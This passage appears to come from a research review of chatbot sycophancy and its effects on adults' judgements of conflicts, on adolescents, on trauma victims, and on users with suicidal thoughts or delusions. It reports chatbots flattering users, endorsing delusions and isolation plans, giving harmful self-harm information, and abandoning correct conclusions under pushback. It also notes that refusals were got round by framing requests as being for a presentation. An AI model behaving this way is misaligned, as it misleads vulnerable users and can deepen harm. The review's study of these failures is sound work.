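In study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit, where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man visiting his brother at Christmas tells his parents that his wife is pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas in tears. Participants read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they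 were to repair the damage by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The researchers also varied the tone, so that some replies opened with "Hey there" and sounded like a friend, while others were impersonal.

In study 2b, the researchers gave the impersonal replies to another 801 people, but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The 800 people in study 3 recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

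The table shows how the people who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a (imagined dilemma, tone varied) | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Study 2b (imagined dilemma, stated source varied) | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
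| Study 3 (real conflict, live chat) | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The points are easier to interpret than the percentages because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. In the live chats, people the chatbot criticised rated themselves at about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale, and people it supported rated themselves at about 5.2. The two groups' willingness to make amends differed by only half a point.

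The effects were smallest in the live chats, where people discussed their own lives. People judging an imagined dilemma know little beyond what the chatbot tells them, whereas people in a real quarrel know the other person and have probably already made up their minds. The live chats are therefore the best guide to real use, and the larger effects from the imagined dilemmas probably overstate a chatbot's influence on someone in a real quarrel.

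Neither the tone of the reply nor who people believed had written it significantly changed these effects. A friendly reply that told people they were wrong had much the same effect as an impersonal one. This supports the distinction between comfort and agreement, since it was the verdict that shifted people's judgement. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse than people who believed a human had written it, but it influenced them about as much.

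The messages participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma come closest to measuring behaviour. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. However, the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so their messages partly restated the verdict they had just read. Participants also did not have to send the messages.

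### Missing perspectives and apparent neutrality

Cheng and colleagues examined the live chats to find out why approval has this effect. The sycophantic chatbot invited people to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one. If someone has left her brother out of a party, a chatbot that discusses her wish to keep it small directs her attention to her own reasons. The researchers cite earlier evidence that people focused on themselves are less inclined to make amends. But the sycophantic chatbot both approved and rarely raised the other person's point of view, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers could separate them by comparing approving replies that explain how the brother might feel with approving replies that don't.

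Users may also mistake agreement for impartial judgment. The models seldom told people outright that they were right. Stanford's account of the study (2026) describes someone who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. Language like this sounds like analysis, so a user may not notice that the chatbot is agreeing with him.

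In study 2b, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. They felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. Apparent objectivity may make flattery more persuasive. But participants judged the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, and those who had already accepted its verdict may have called the adviser objective for that reason.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later tested this more directly by making the chatbot seem less objective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot, and some saw a label warning that it "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong". The label reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective, but it did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or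 on their willingness to repair the conflict. A simpler label, saying only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect.

If agreement persuaded people mainly because it seemed objective, the warning should have weakened the effect. The label may have changed perceptions too little to matter, or people may call an adviser objective because they agree with it. The result also fits poorly with the Bayesian account, in which a user who learns that a chatbot flatters everyone should give its agreement less weight. These people trusted the chatbot less, yet it still influenced them. They may have been responding more to the content of the replies than to the chatbot's reliability. A reason to think you were right can be convincing whoever gives it, and a warning label does not add the other person's side of the story.

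### Did approval raise confidence, or did criticism lower it?

All three experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and participants in the live chats rated themselves only afterwards. The one-point gap in how right people felt could therefore mean that approval raised ratings by a point, that criticism lowered them by a point, or some combination of the two. Only the first would fully support the premise that affirmation strengthens a belief. If criticism caused the whole gap, the approving chatbot left people no surer than before.

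There is some reason to expect criticism to change a user's confidence more than agreement does. In the example of the girl and her friends, a user who knew exactly how often the chatbot flattered people would move from 60% to 63% after an agreement and to 43% after an objection. The objection accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points between those two outcomes. In the number puzzle, people likewise lost far more confidence from contrary examples than they gained from supporting ones.

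The only published comparison that addresses this question for personal conflicts is a preregistered study of 1,099 people (the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis in advance), which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in a footnote. After one conversation, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than people who had used a neutral one, and they were no less able or willing to see things from that person's perspective.

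The study was probably large enough to detect an effect as large as the one Cheng and colleagues reported. The published margins of error suggest that the gaps in their live chats were about 0.6 standard deviations for people's belief that they were right and 0.3 for their willingness to repair the relationship. A study with 1,099 people in two equal groups would usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

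However, the two teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, whereas the other team asked its 1,099 participants about the other person. Someone can come away feeling that she was right to keep her party small without thinking any worse of her brother. The negative result from the study of 1,099 people is more relevant to a boy who believes that his friends have betrayed him, because his belief is about other people. The results of Cheng and colleagues are closer to the case of a boy who is planning revenge and wants to hear that it is justified.

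People might also have read the neutral replies as tacit approval, which is why Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition. If so, both groups felt that the chatbot supported them, and the study shows only that explicit approval adds little to tacit approval.

Other comparisons with a neutral chatbot gave mixed results. In another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot said it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next. In the three-week study, people felt no more certain of their views after sycophantic conversations than after neutral ones. A decisive experiment would add a critical chatbot and an unrelated chat to the comparison, and measure people's views of themselves and of the other person before and after. Rathje and colleagues used a design close to this one, but for political views, and found that agreement and disagreement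 moved people in opposite directions.

There is good evidence that adults are surer they behaved well after talking to an approving chatbot than after talking to a critical one. For personal conflicts, it is still uncertain whether approval makes them surer than they were before. How much this matters depends on what the chatbot replaces. A girl who would otherwise have asked a blunt older sister goes without her sister's correction, even if the chatbot makes her no more certain, but she may lose very little if she would have asked nobody.

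### The exchange of letters in *Science*

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish cause and effect but questioned the human standard used in the study's first part. Popular Reddit comments and expert replies may not resemble ordinary conversation, in which people also flatter each other. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the letter's warning that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

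Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right standard depends on the role a chatbot plays. People often treat chatbots as neutral outsiders, so the researchers had compared them with people who had no stake in the conflict. They conceded that close friends might approve more or less often than strangers, and called this an open question.

In study 2a, a warm and friendly style did not account for the effect, which is a good answer to the worry that warmth itself distorts judgement. But every reply in study 2a gave a verdict, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chatbot acknowledges someone's feelings and leaves the question of blame open.

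### Stated intentions and real apologies

Apart from the messages in the imagined dilemmas, the *Science* experiments measured what people said they would do. A participant's rating of "I should apologize" may not match whether they later apologized. The researchers also took the ratings minutes after the conversation, so the ratings can't show how long the effect lasted.

The researchers limited the live chats to people who could recall a dispute similar to one of four examples, all fairly minor and open to argument on both sides. This excluded abuse and theft and reduced the risk of causing distress or real damage, but it also excluded the situations that worry critics most. People may be easier to sway about a party invitation, where the facts support either side, than about an assault.

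The participants in the *Science* experiments had a mean age of 38, and those in the number puzzle were about five years older, so we need separate evidence to know whether teenagers respond the same way. Timing may also matter. The people in the live chats were looking back on old disputes, often knowing how they had turned out. A boy who writes to a chatbot an hour after a fight is still deciding what happened and what to do about it, so a reply could influence him more.

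## Whether adolescents and victims of violence are more easily affected

The main experiments on sycophancy recruited adults. No published experiment appears to have given affirming replies to some adolescents and non-affirming replies to others, then measured their beliefs. The closest Cheng and colleagues came to studying teenagers was asking adults to imagine being a 15-year-old girl who offends her mother by saying that her aunt "actually raised me".

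Cinoo Lee, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2026) that the implications could be "even more critical for kids and teenagers", who are still developing emotional skills, but the study did not test this. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) notes that research on how chatbots treat young people in vulnerable situations is scarce. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) used simulated rather than real students. Most of the case for a larger effect in teenagers therefore rests on how they respond to other people.

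### The closest experiment with adolescents

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot talks like a loyal friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the "transparent" version, it mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about students in general. Both versions are kind and encourage the student to raise the problem with the group. One parent of each adolescent read the same conversations.

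Of the adolescents who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one. On five-point scales, the adolescents felt much closer to the relational chatbot (3.6 compared with 2.8) and trusted it slightly more (3.9 compared with 3.6), but did not find it significantly more helpful.

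Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also had worse family relationships (by about half a standard deviation) and more anxiety (by slightly more than that) than those who preferred the transparent one. The groups did not differ significantly in depression. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so these estimates are imprecise. Still, the pattern suggests that chatbots designed to talk like a friend appeal most to young people who lack support.

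The researchers meant the conversations to differ only in style, but the transparent chatbot suggests an innocent reason why the classmates didn't listen, and the relational chatbot never does. When the student can't understand why nobody listened, the transparent chatbot replies that groups sometimes overlook good ideas "unintentionally". When the student says that the others don't seem to care, the relational chatbot answers that it cares. Most of the adolescents preferred the relational conversation, which didn't question the student's suspicion, though probably because it was warmer. Kim and colleagues did not ask the adolescents whether they thought the classmates had ignored the student on purpose, so the study can't show whether either conversation affected that belief.

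### Approval and identity

Adolescents change their judgements more than adults when they learn what others think. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Lisa Knoll and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate how risky everyday situations were. Each visitor then saw a rating that supposedly came from either teenagers or adults, and rated the situation again. All age groups moved towards the rating they had seen, but younger people moved further. Only those aged 12 to 14 moved further towards teenagers' ratings than towards adults' ratings.

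This is good evidence about risk ratings, but it's hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot is neither a teenager nor an adult, and its influence on a thirteen-year-old may depend on which it resembles more. Also, the visitors in Knoll's study moved towards people who disagreed with them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot repeats the opinion that the user already holds. A teenager who is more easily influenced could become surer of her opinion when a chatbot agrees with her, but she could equally be more willing to reconsider it when a chatbot questions her.

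Flattery may make an insecure child more cautious instead of more confident, at least about drawing. In an experiment that Eddie Brummelman and colleagues published in 2014, 240 children aged 8 to 13 copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note from a supposed professional painter. Some notes called the drawing beautiful, some called it incredibly beautiful, and some contained no praise. After being told their drawing was incredibly beautiful, children with low self-esteem were less likely to choose a difficult drawing as their next task, while those with high self-esteem were more likely to.

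Teenagers may also be affected more because they are still working out who they are. The psychologist Erik Erikson considered this the central task of adolescence, and James Marcia later described it as a process of exploring possibilities and then committing to some. A less settled belief can shift further. If a chatbot's agreement triples the odds a person gives to a belief, a girl who was 50% sure becomes 75% sure, while a woman who was 95% sure becomes only 98% sure.

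Teenagers seem to use chatbots for this kind of exploration. Some described Character.AI as a place to show parts of themselves that felt unsafe to show offline, according to *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and said this had helped them realise that their assigned gender did not fit. A chatbot that welcomes every identity a user tries out could help one person discover something true about themselves, but it could also encourage another to settle on the idea that he is a coward.

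Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 students (average age 16) at three schools in Shanghai and found no clear link between how settled the students' identity was and how much they trusted chatbots. Those with a firmer identity reported slightly more trust, but the correlation was weak (0.13) and could easily have been due to chance.

### Friends, quarrels and co-rumination

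As children grow up, they tend to settle quarrels more by negotiating and less by using force or threats. A woman of 38 has probably had several friendships survive a bad argument, which gives her reason to doubt that the latest argument has ended a friendship. A girl of 13 may have no such experience, so she may be more inclined to accept a chatbot's view that an argument has revealed her friend's true character. This is plausible, but no study has tested whether people who have repaired more relationships are less affected by a chatbot's agreement.

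Using a chatbot could also deprive a teenager of practice at difficult conversations. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports on research by Ha and colleagues, who warn of "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to AI instead of having these conversations with the people involved. EducationHQ reports that some of their young participants mentioned seeking validation from a chatbot after arguing with a partner. But a teenager may also use a chatbot to prepare for a difficult conversation, as the student in Kim's experiment does.

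Even careful advice can take one side of a quarrel for granted. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* gives an example of a restrained reply to a teenager who has fought with her best friend and says the friend gets jealous. The reply suggests she tell her friend, "When you get jealous, I feel pressured." This is calm and practical, but it assumes the friend is jealous, when she may simply have been hurt that the girl forgot her birthday. An adult might notice this more readily than a thirteen-year-old, who could repeat the line word for word and restart the fight.

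The best evidence that sympathetic agreement can harm adolescents comes from research on co-rumination, in which friends go over the same problems again and again. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren, from about 8 to 15 years old, for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start grew closer to their friends but also became more depressed and anxious. Those changes predicted more co-rumination. Boys who co-ruminated also grew closer to their friends, but did not become more depressed or anxious.

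The study followed the same children over time, which makes it stronger than a single survey, but it did not randomly assign anyone to co-ruminate. A girl whose parents were divorcing might have talked about her problems more and become more depressed because of the divorce. The study also doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of repetition. A friend who challenged every gloomy thought might still keep a girl's attention on her troubles.

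Conversations with chatbots only partly resemble co-rumination between friends. A friend eventually gets bored, wants to talk about her own problems or has to go to bed, while a chatbot will continue for as long as the user does. But a chatbot has no troubles of its own to add, and a developer can train it to change the subject or suggest something practical. If talking to a chatbot made a girl just as depressed as co-ruminating with a friend, she would still be worse off, because she would not have gained a closer friendship.

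### Scepticism, and the small effect of personal traits

Many teenagers notice that chatbots agree too readily. Qiu and colleagues interviewed 15 of their students, aged 16 to 19, and some found chatbots' replies "excessively compliant". One 18-year-old said conflict is a crucial part of emotional experience and unconditional compliance gives only temporary comfort. In the Surgo Health survey that MindSite News describes, a young user complained that a chatbot "just tells me what I want to hear" and didn't help them think through their emotions. Teenagers seldom raise the subject on Reddit, according to *What Parents Can See* (2026), but one worried that an AI that never criticises "might just strengthen your negative thoughts".

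The Shanghai students were much less sceptical about schoolwork. One said that if she was unsure of an answer and the chatbot gave a different one, "I'll definitely believe it". Few of them confided in chatbots, so their high overall trust is little evidence that they would trust emotional advice. The more resilient students trusted chatbots slightly more, and among students older than about sixteen and a half, the socially anxious ones trusted them less. These findings don't fit the idea that the most fragile teenagers are the most trusting, although anxious adolescents in Kim's younger American sample did prefer the friendlier chatbot.

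Low trust doesn't prevent people from using chatbots for support. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that two in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Scepticism may not prevent influence either. Adults who saw a label warning them about sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, but the chatbot affected their judgement of a conflict about as much as it did without the label.

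The adult experiments also provide some evidence against certain kinds of people being much more vulnerable. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested whether about 20 traits, including age, gender, personality and use of AI, changed the effect of approval on six outcomes in each of two experiments. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one result remained significant. In the imagined dilemmas, approval had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had a positive attitude to AI, but this did not hold in the live chats. Without the correction, 12 of roughly 250 combinations of trait and outcome were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

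Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. If so, we should expect an effect in adolescents too, but not necessarily a larger one. However, the sample contained only adults, so we may learn little about 14-year-olds from the lack of a difference between 25- and 55-year-olds. With about 800 participants, an overall effect is also much easier to detect than a difference in that effect between groups, so the experiments could have missed a moderate difference even among adults.

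### The beliefs that violence leaves

Victims of violence may come to believe that the attack was their own fault, that nobody can be trusted, or that they will never be safe again. In an influential theory published in 2000, the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark argue that such beliefs prolong post-traumatic stress by making a past event feel like a present threat. The fifteen-year-old from the earlier examples can walk home on Tuesday if he thinks he was just unlucky, but if he thinks everyone can see he is weak, every street will seem dangerous. He may then avoid going out, and so never discover that most walks end without trouble.

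The evidence from young people generally supports this theory. Richard Meiser-Stedman and colleagues followed children and adolescents for six months after an assault or a road accident, and reported in 2009 that beliefs of this kind helped to explain why some continued to have symptoms while others recovered. A 2017 review by Mitchell and colleagues found a strong correlation, about 0.6, between such beliefs and post-traumatic stress in young people. But that figure partly reflects overlapping definitions, since the American diagnostic manual counts distorted blame and persistent negative beliefs as symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

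Victims may also become quicker to see hostility in other people. Psychologists call interpreting an ambiguous act, such as a shove in a crowded corridor, as deliberate "hostile attribution". In 1990, Kenneth Dodge and colleagues reported that young children whose parents had physically abused them were more likely to interpret other children's behaviour this way, and were later more aggressive at school.

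A larger study by Dodge and colleagues, published in 2015, followed 1,299 children in nine countries for four years. The researchers described ten ambiguous provocations and asked each child what the other person had intended and how the child would respond. Each child was more likely to choose an aggressive response to the provocations he or she saw as hostile. Children who saw hostility more often also had more behaviour problems later, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier aggression. A 2019 review of 111 studies by Verhoef and colleagues found a modest link between hostile attribution and aggression, with more and less aggressive children differing in hostile attribution by about a third of a standard deviation.

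Feedback from a computer can change how adolescents interpret other people. In a small trial published in 2013, Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues showed 46 young people aged 11 to 16, all at high risk of offending, faces with expressions between happy and angry. For one group, the program labeled as happy some of the ambiguous faces that participants had been calling angry. Over the next two weeks, both the participants and the staff who worked with them reported less aggression in this group than in the other.

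The trial moved interpretations in the kinder direction, and trying to make high-risk teenagers see more hostility would be unethical. It also used hundreds of quick judgements about faces, which have little in common with a conversation. But the trial makes it more plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a hostile interpretation by repeatedly confirming it, and that a chatbot could weaken one.

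Surveys suggest that young people who have experienced bullying or violence would have more opportunity to be affected. In the Surgo Health survey, those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely as others to belong to the group that used chatbots most heavily for emotional support. Neither that survey nor the larger one of British teenagers asked whether chatbots had changed what victims believed.

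### How therapists question these beliefs

In trauma-focused therapy, the therapist first helps the young person feel safe enough to describe what happened. The therapist then looks for the conclusions he has drawn from it and asks questions that let him test them, rather than agreeing with him or flatly contradicting him. To examine self-blame, for example, a therapist may ask him to list everyone who contributed to the attack and divide the responsibility among them. If he starts with the boys who hit him, he has much less left to assign to himself.

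The table shows how this might work for the fifteen-year-old. Each belief may be partly true, so the questions are requests for facts rather than statements that he is wrong.

| Belief | What may be true | Where it goes too far | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was my fault" | He took a route that a friend had warned him about | The older boys chose to beat him up | "What did you know when you set off?" |
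| "Nobody can be trusted" | One friend told the attackers where to find him | He is judging everyone by that friend | "Who has helped you since it happened?" |
| "I'm never safe" | The boys may still be looking for him | Some places and times are much safer than others | "Where did you feel all right this week?" |
| "That boy stared at me on purpose" | The boy may have meant it as a threat | People stare for many reasons | "What else could it have meant?" |

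Some evidence suggests that the treatment works partly by changing beliefs about the trauma. In a 2007 trial by Patrick Smith and colleagues, 24 children and adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder either had cognitive behavioural therapy or stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, 92% of those who had therapy no longer had the disorder, compared with 42% of those on the waiting list. Changes in these beliefs accounted for part of the difference. The trial was very small, but larger ones have since found a similar link between changes in these beliefs and recovery.

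A chatbot that agreed with each belief in the table would be doing the opposite of what the therapist does, but this doesn't prove that its agreement would make the boy worse. The therapist questions his beliefs over weeks of regular sessions, as someone he has come to trust, and much of the improvement could come from other parts of the treatment, such as describing the attack in detail. The 42% who recovered on the waiting list also show that many young people get better without anyone systematically questioning their beliefs. To harm them, a chatbot's agreement would have to interfere with a recovery already under way.

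Some people don't want to be asked questions when they are upset. *Exploring Socio-Cultural Challenges and Opportunities in Designing Mental Health Chatbots for Adolescents* (2025), a study in India, describes a participant who liked a chatbot because it pushed them to think about their situation, unlike ChatGPT, which gave direct answers. Another wanted comforting words and said that questions about things they hadn't thought of caused more stress. A therapist can see that a patient has had enough and return to the question next week, but a chatbot may not be able to tell, and the teenager can close it or find one that agrees with them.

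### When the fear is accurate

A victim who expects more violence may be right. People who have been attacked once are more likely than others to be attacked again, partly because they often still live near their attackers or go to the same school. If older boys have told a teenager they will be waiting for him on Friday, his fear is reasonable. Good therapists therefore check whether a young person is safe now before questioning their fears.

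Hostile attribution can also be reasonable. Dodge's vignettes describe acts whose intent is unclear, but a boy whose classmates have shoved him every day for a month has good reason to think the next shove is deliberate. Believing him and helping him tell an adult would be much more useful than questioning his interpretation.

A victim who is right about the danger and one who sees danger everywhere would give the same answer to a survey question about feeling unsafe. Researchers would need to know what had happened to each victim before they could tell whether a chatbot had distorted anyone's beliefs.

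### From one quarrel to a view of the world

The adult experiments measured how right people felt about a single conflict, which is much narrower than their view of people in general. A boy could become surer that one classmate meant to ignore him without concluding that most people are hostile. He would conclude that only if he saw many incidents as examples of the same hostility. A chatbot might encourage him to see them that way by agreeing with him about each one, especially if it remembered earlier incidents and mentioned them. No study has followed young users to see whether this happens.

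Research on trauma shows that some young victims hold beliefs that predict continuing distress or aggression, and that careful questioning can weaken those beliefs. If a victim talks to a chatbot that agrees with them instead of someone who would have questioned these beliefs, they lose a chance to reconsider. The evidence doesn't show how often that happens, whether the chatbot's agreement strengthens the beliefs, or whether the effect is larger for adolescents than for adults.

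Researchers could begin to answer the last question without exposing anyone to a dangerous belief. They could give adolescents and adults a mild, ambiguous problem, like the ignored ideas in Kim's experiment, and assign each person to one of three equally warm chatbots. One would agree that the classmates had ignored the ideas on purpose, one would ask what else might explain it, and one would only sympathise. Participants would say before the conversation, after it and a week later how deliberate they thought the classmates' behaviour was. They would also judge a few unrelated incidents, to show whether any change had spread beyond the group project. If the study included enough young people who had been bullied, the researchers could compare them with the rest.

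## When the affirmed belief concerns self-harm, delusion or violence

Most evidence on how chatbots respond to these beliefs comes from researchers posing as teenagers, transcripts of conversations that ended badly, and lawsuits. Reports on this evidence often merge three failures: affirming a dangerous belief, giving dangerous information, and failing to direct someone to help. If a girl writes that her family would be better off without her, a chatbot could agree that she is a burden, tell her how to hurt herself, or sympathise for an hour without suggesting that she talk to anyone. Only the first reply would be sycophantic. The other two could do as much harm, but a chatbot with no tendency to flatter could also give them.

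A model that is rarely sycophantic can still fail to discourage harm. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues' replay of harmful conversations, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic, with sycophancy in 9.9% of its replies. But in the conversations chosen to test whether models discourage harm, it did so in only 5.0% of its replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

### Self-harm, starvation and the wish to die

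People who think about suicide often want to live as well as to die, so a reply could push them either way. In the psychologist Thomas Joiner's influential theory, the wish to die grows when people feel both that they don't belong and that they burden others. These beliefs about other people are often wrong. A chatbot that tells a girl her friends never cared about her could therefore make things worse without mentioning suicide. Similarly, a girl with an eating disorder who believes she is worthless unless she loses weight may ask only for a diet, and giving her one would affirm that belief.

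Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested explicit approval. He played three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Replika, two Character.AI characters and several apps marketed as therapeutic support. Each teenager asked for approval of two bad ideas, and Clark pressed the chatbot for a clear answer. The chatbots explicitly supported the idea in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%. (The counts in the paper's tables add up to 20.)

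One of the three was a depressed 15-year-old who had stopped her medication and therapy. Nine of the ten chatbots supported her plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without speaking to another person. They called it "mature" or "bold", and some offered to draft a letter persuading her parents. Three also supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", though Clark doubts they recognised this as a reference to suicide. When a teenager mentioned self-harm explicitly, every chatbot responded firmly.

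Developers seem to have taught chatbots to resist obvious dangers, but not requests to cut off all human contact. Yet a month alone might make a depressed girl surer that nobody wants her. Clark's method may have raised the rate of approval, since he praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them when they hesitated. He also designed the scenarios and scored the answers himself, and did not put the same requests to human therapists.

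*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of whether chatbots recognise an emergency and direct the user to help. The researchers held 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, posing as adolescents who were suicidal, had been sexually assaulted or were using drugs. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had produced each transcript, judged 83% of the general-purpose assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companion chatbots'. The assistants referred the user to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%. The paediatricians also gave top marks for empathy to 93% of the assistants' responses and 42% of the companions'.

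*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, focused on dangerous information. The group's researchers invented three 13-year-olds, wrote 20 prompts for each about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and sent every prompt to ChatGPT 20 times. They classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. According to Euronews (2025), ChatGPT often gave a crisis line as well, and when it refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. A test that only looks for a helpline number can therefore miss dangerous advice in the same reply.

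Chatbots sometimes comfort users without agreeing with them. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as adolescents and asked two chatbots about food and weight. When one persona kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots acknowledged the wish and explained why losing weight quickly was a bad idea at that age. But they gave advice without asking about the adolescent's situation, so they could easily have missed a serious disorder behind an ordinary question.

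### Single messages and long conversations

Many safety tests consist of one message and one reply, and chatbots do best when that message is explicit. An earlier paper led by Jared Moore, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), tested less obvious messages. In one message, the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question that hints at a suicide plan. The models responded inappropriately to such messages at least 20% of the time and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking.

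Those models are now old. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, review the research since then from the perspective of Crisis Text Line, the American text-message service where they work. They report that newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager says directly that she wants to die. But chatbots still miss hints, ambiguous remarks and warning signs spread over several messages, which is how adolescents often reveal that they are suicidal. They found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots.

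Late in 2025, testers from Common Sense Media posed as teenagers with various mental health problems in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the chatbots handled brief, explicit mentions of suicide better than the full range of conditions. In one exchange, Meta AI recognised the signs of an eating disorder but then accepted the tester's explanation that it was only an upset stomach. Giving up a correct conclusion because the user disagrees is sycophancy in its original sense.

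*DelusionEval* estimates the effect of conversation length more precisely. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate to 41.1%. A test that starts a new conversation for each prompt would miss that increase.

Chatbots may also be poor judges of replies to suicidal people. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which models and expert suicidologists rated possible responses to someone who was depressed or suicidal. The models rated too many as appropriate, especially those that sounded warm or validating. If a company uses such a model to grade its chatbot's replies, it could reward bad advice because it sounds kind.

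Even a reply that includes a helpline may not lead the user to get help. In one interview study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none had called a crisis line that a chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Nobody has measured how often young people call a crisis line after a chatbot suggests one.

### Persecution and special callings

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. In the feedback-loop account, a chatbot and its user build one together. Suppose a boy suspects that his classmates are tracking his phone. The chatbot responds as if the suspicion were plausible and suggests other signs that might fit. He looks for them and reports the ones he finds, which gives the chatbot more material for a convincing story. When his mother objects, the story can expand to include her. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues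 (2025) called this a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

Belief in a special destiny can grow in the same way, and because it is pleasant, the user has less reason to question it. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of conversations with simulated users, includes a reply that describes something as "almost like a calling you've been tuning into for a long time". This would be harmless encouragement to most people, but someone in a manic episode could take it as confirmation of the belief.

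*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), examined how false beliefs passed between users and chatbots in real conversations. The strongest influence they found was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed part of a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. Some conversations apparently began as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

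In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had a model judge whether each new reply encouraged delusions or showed other worrying behaviour. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 50.3% of its replies, GPT-4 Turbo in 32.3%, and GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, in 15.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%. Despite OpenAI's improvement since GPT-4o, the researchers found no steady improvement with newer or larger models across companies.

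These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations in which a chatbot had already behaved badly. The rates may also be too low for those conversations, because the chatbots that the users originally talked to, most of them versions of GPT-4o, had encouraged delusions in 86.2% of the same replies. Moore and colleagues suggest that memory or the company's standing instructions may have made the original product worse than the bare model. The judging model also made mistakes, matching human annotators in only 78% of cases.

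The notes that Qwen's larger model wrote before answering show one reason models fail. The model often treated the conversation as fiction, in which anything is allowed. When a user discussed whether AI is conscious, it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but that within the story it was alive. The user may not have known that the model was treating the exchange as a story.

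There is much less evidence for adolescents. One of Clark's invented teenagers was a 16-year-old boy with bipolar disorder who had stopped his medication, was barely sleeping, and wanted to leave school because God had told him to start a street mission. Four of the ten chatbots supported him. In the Common Sense Media tests, Gemini encouraged a supposed teenager who claimed to have a crystal ball that predicted the future. Psychotic disorders often begin in the late teens or early twenties, so some young users will be developing their first symptoms while talking to a chatbot, and their families may not have noticed yet.

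### Revenge and planned violence

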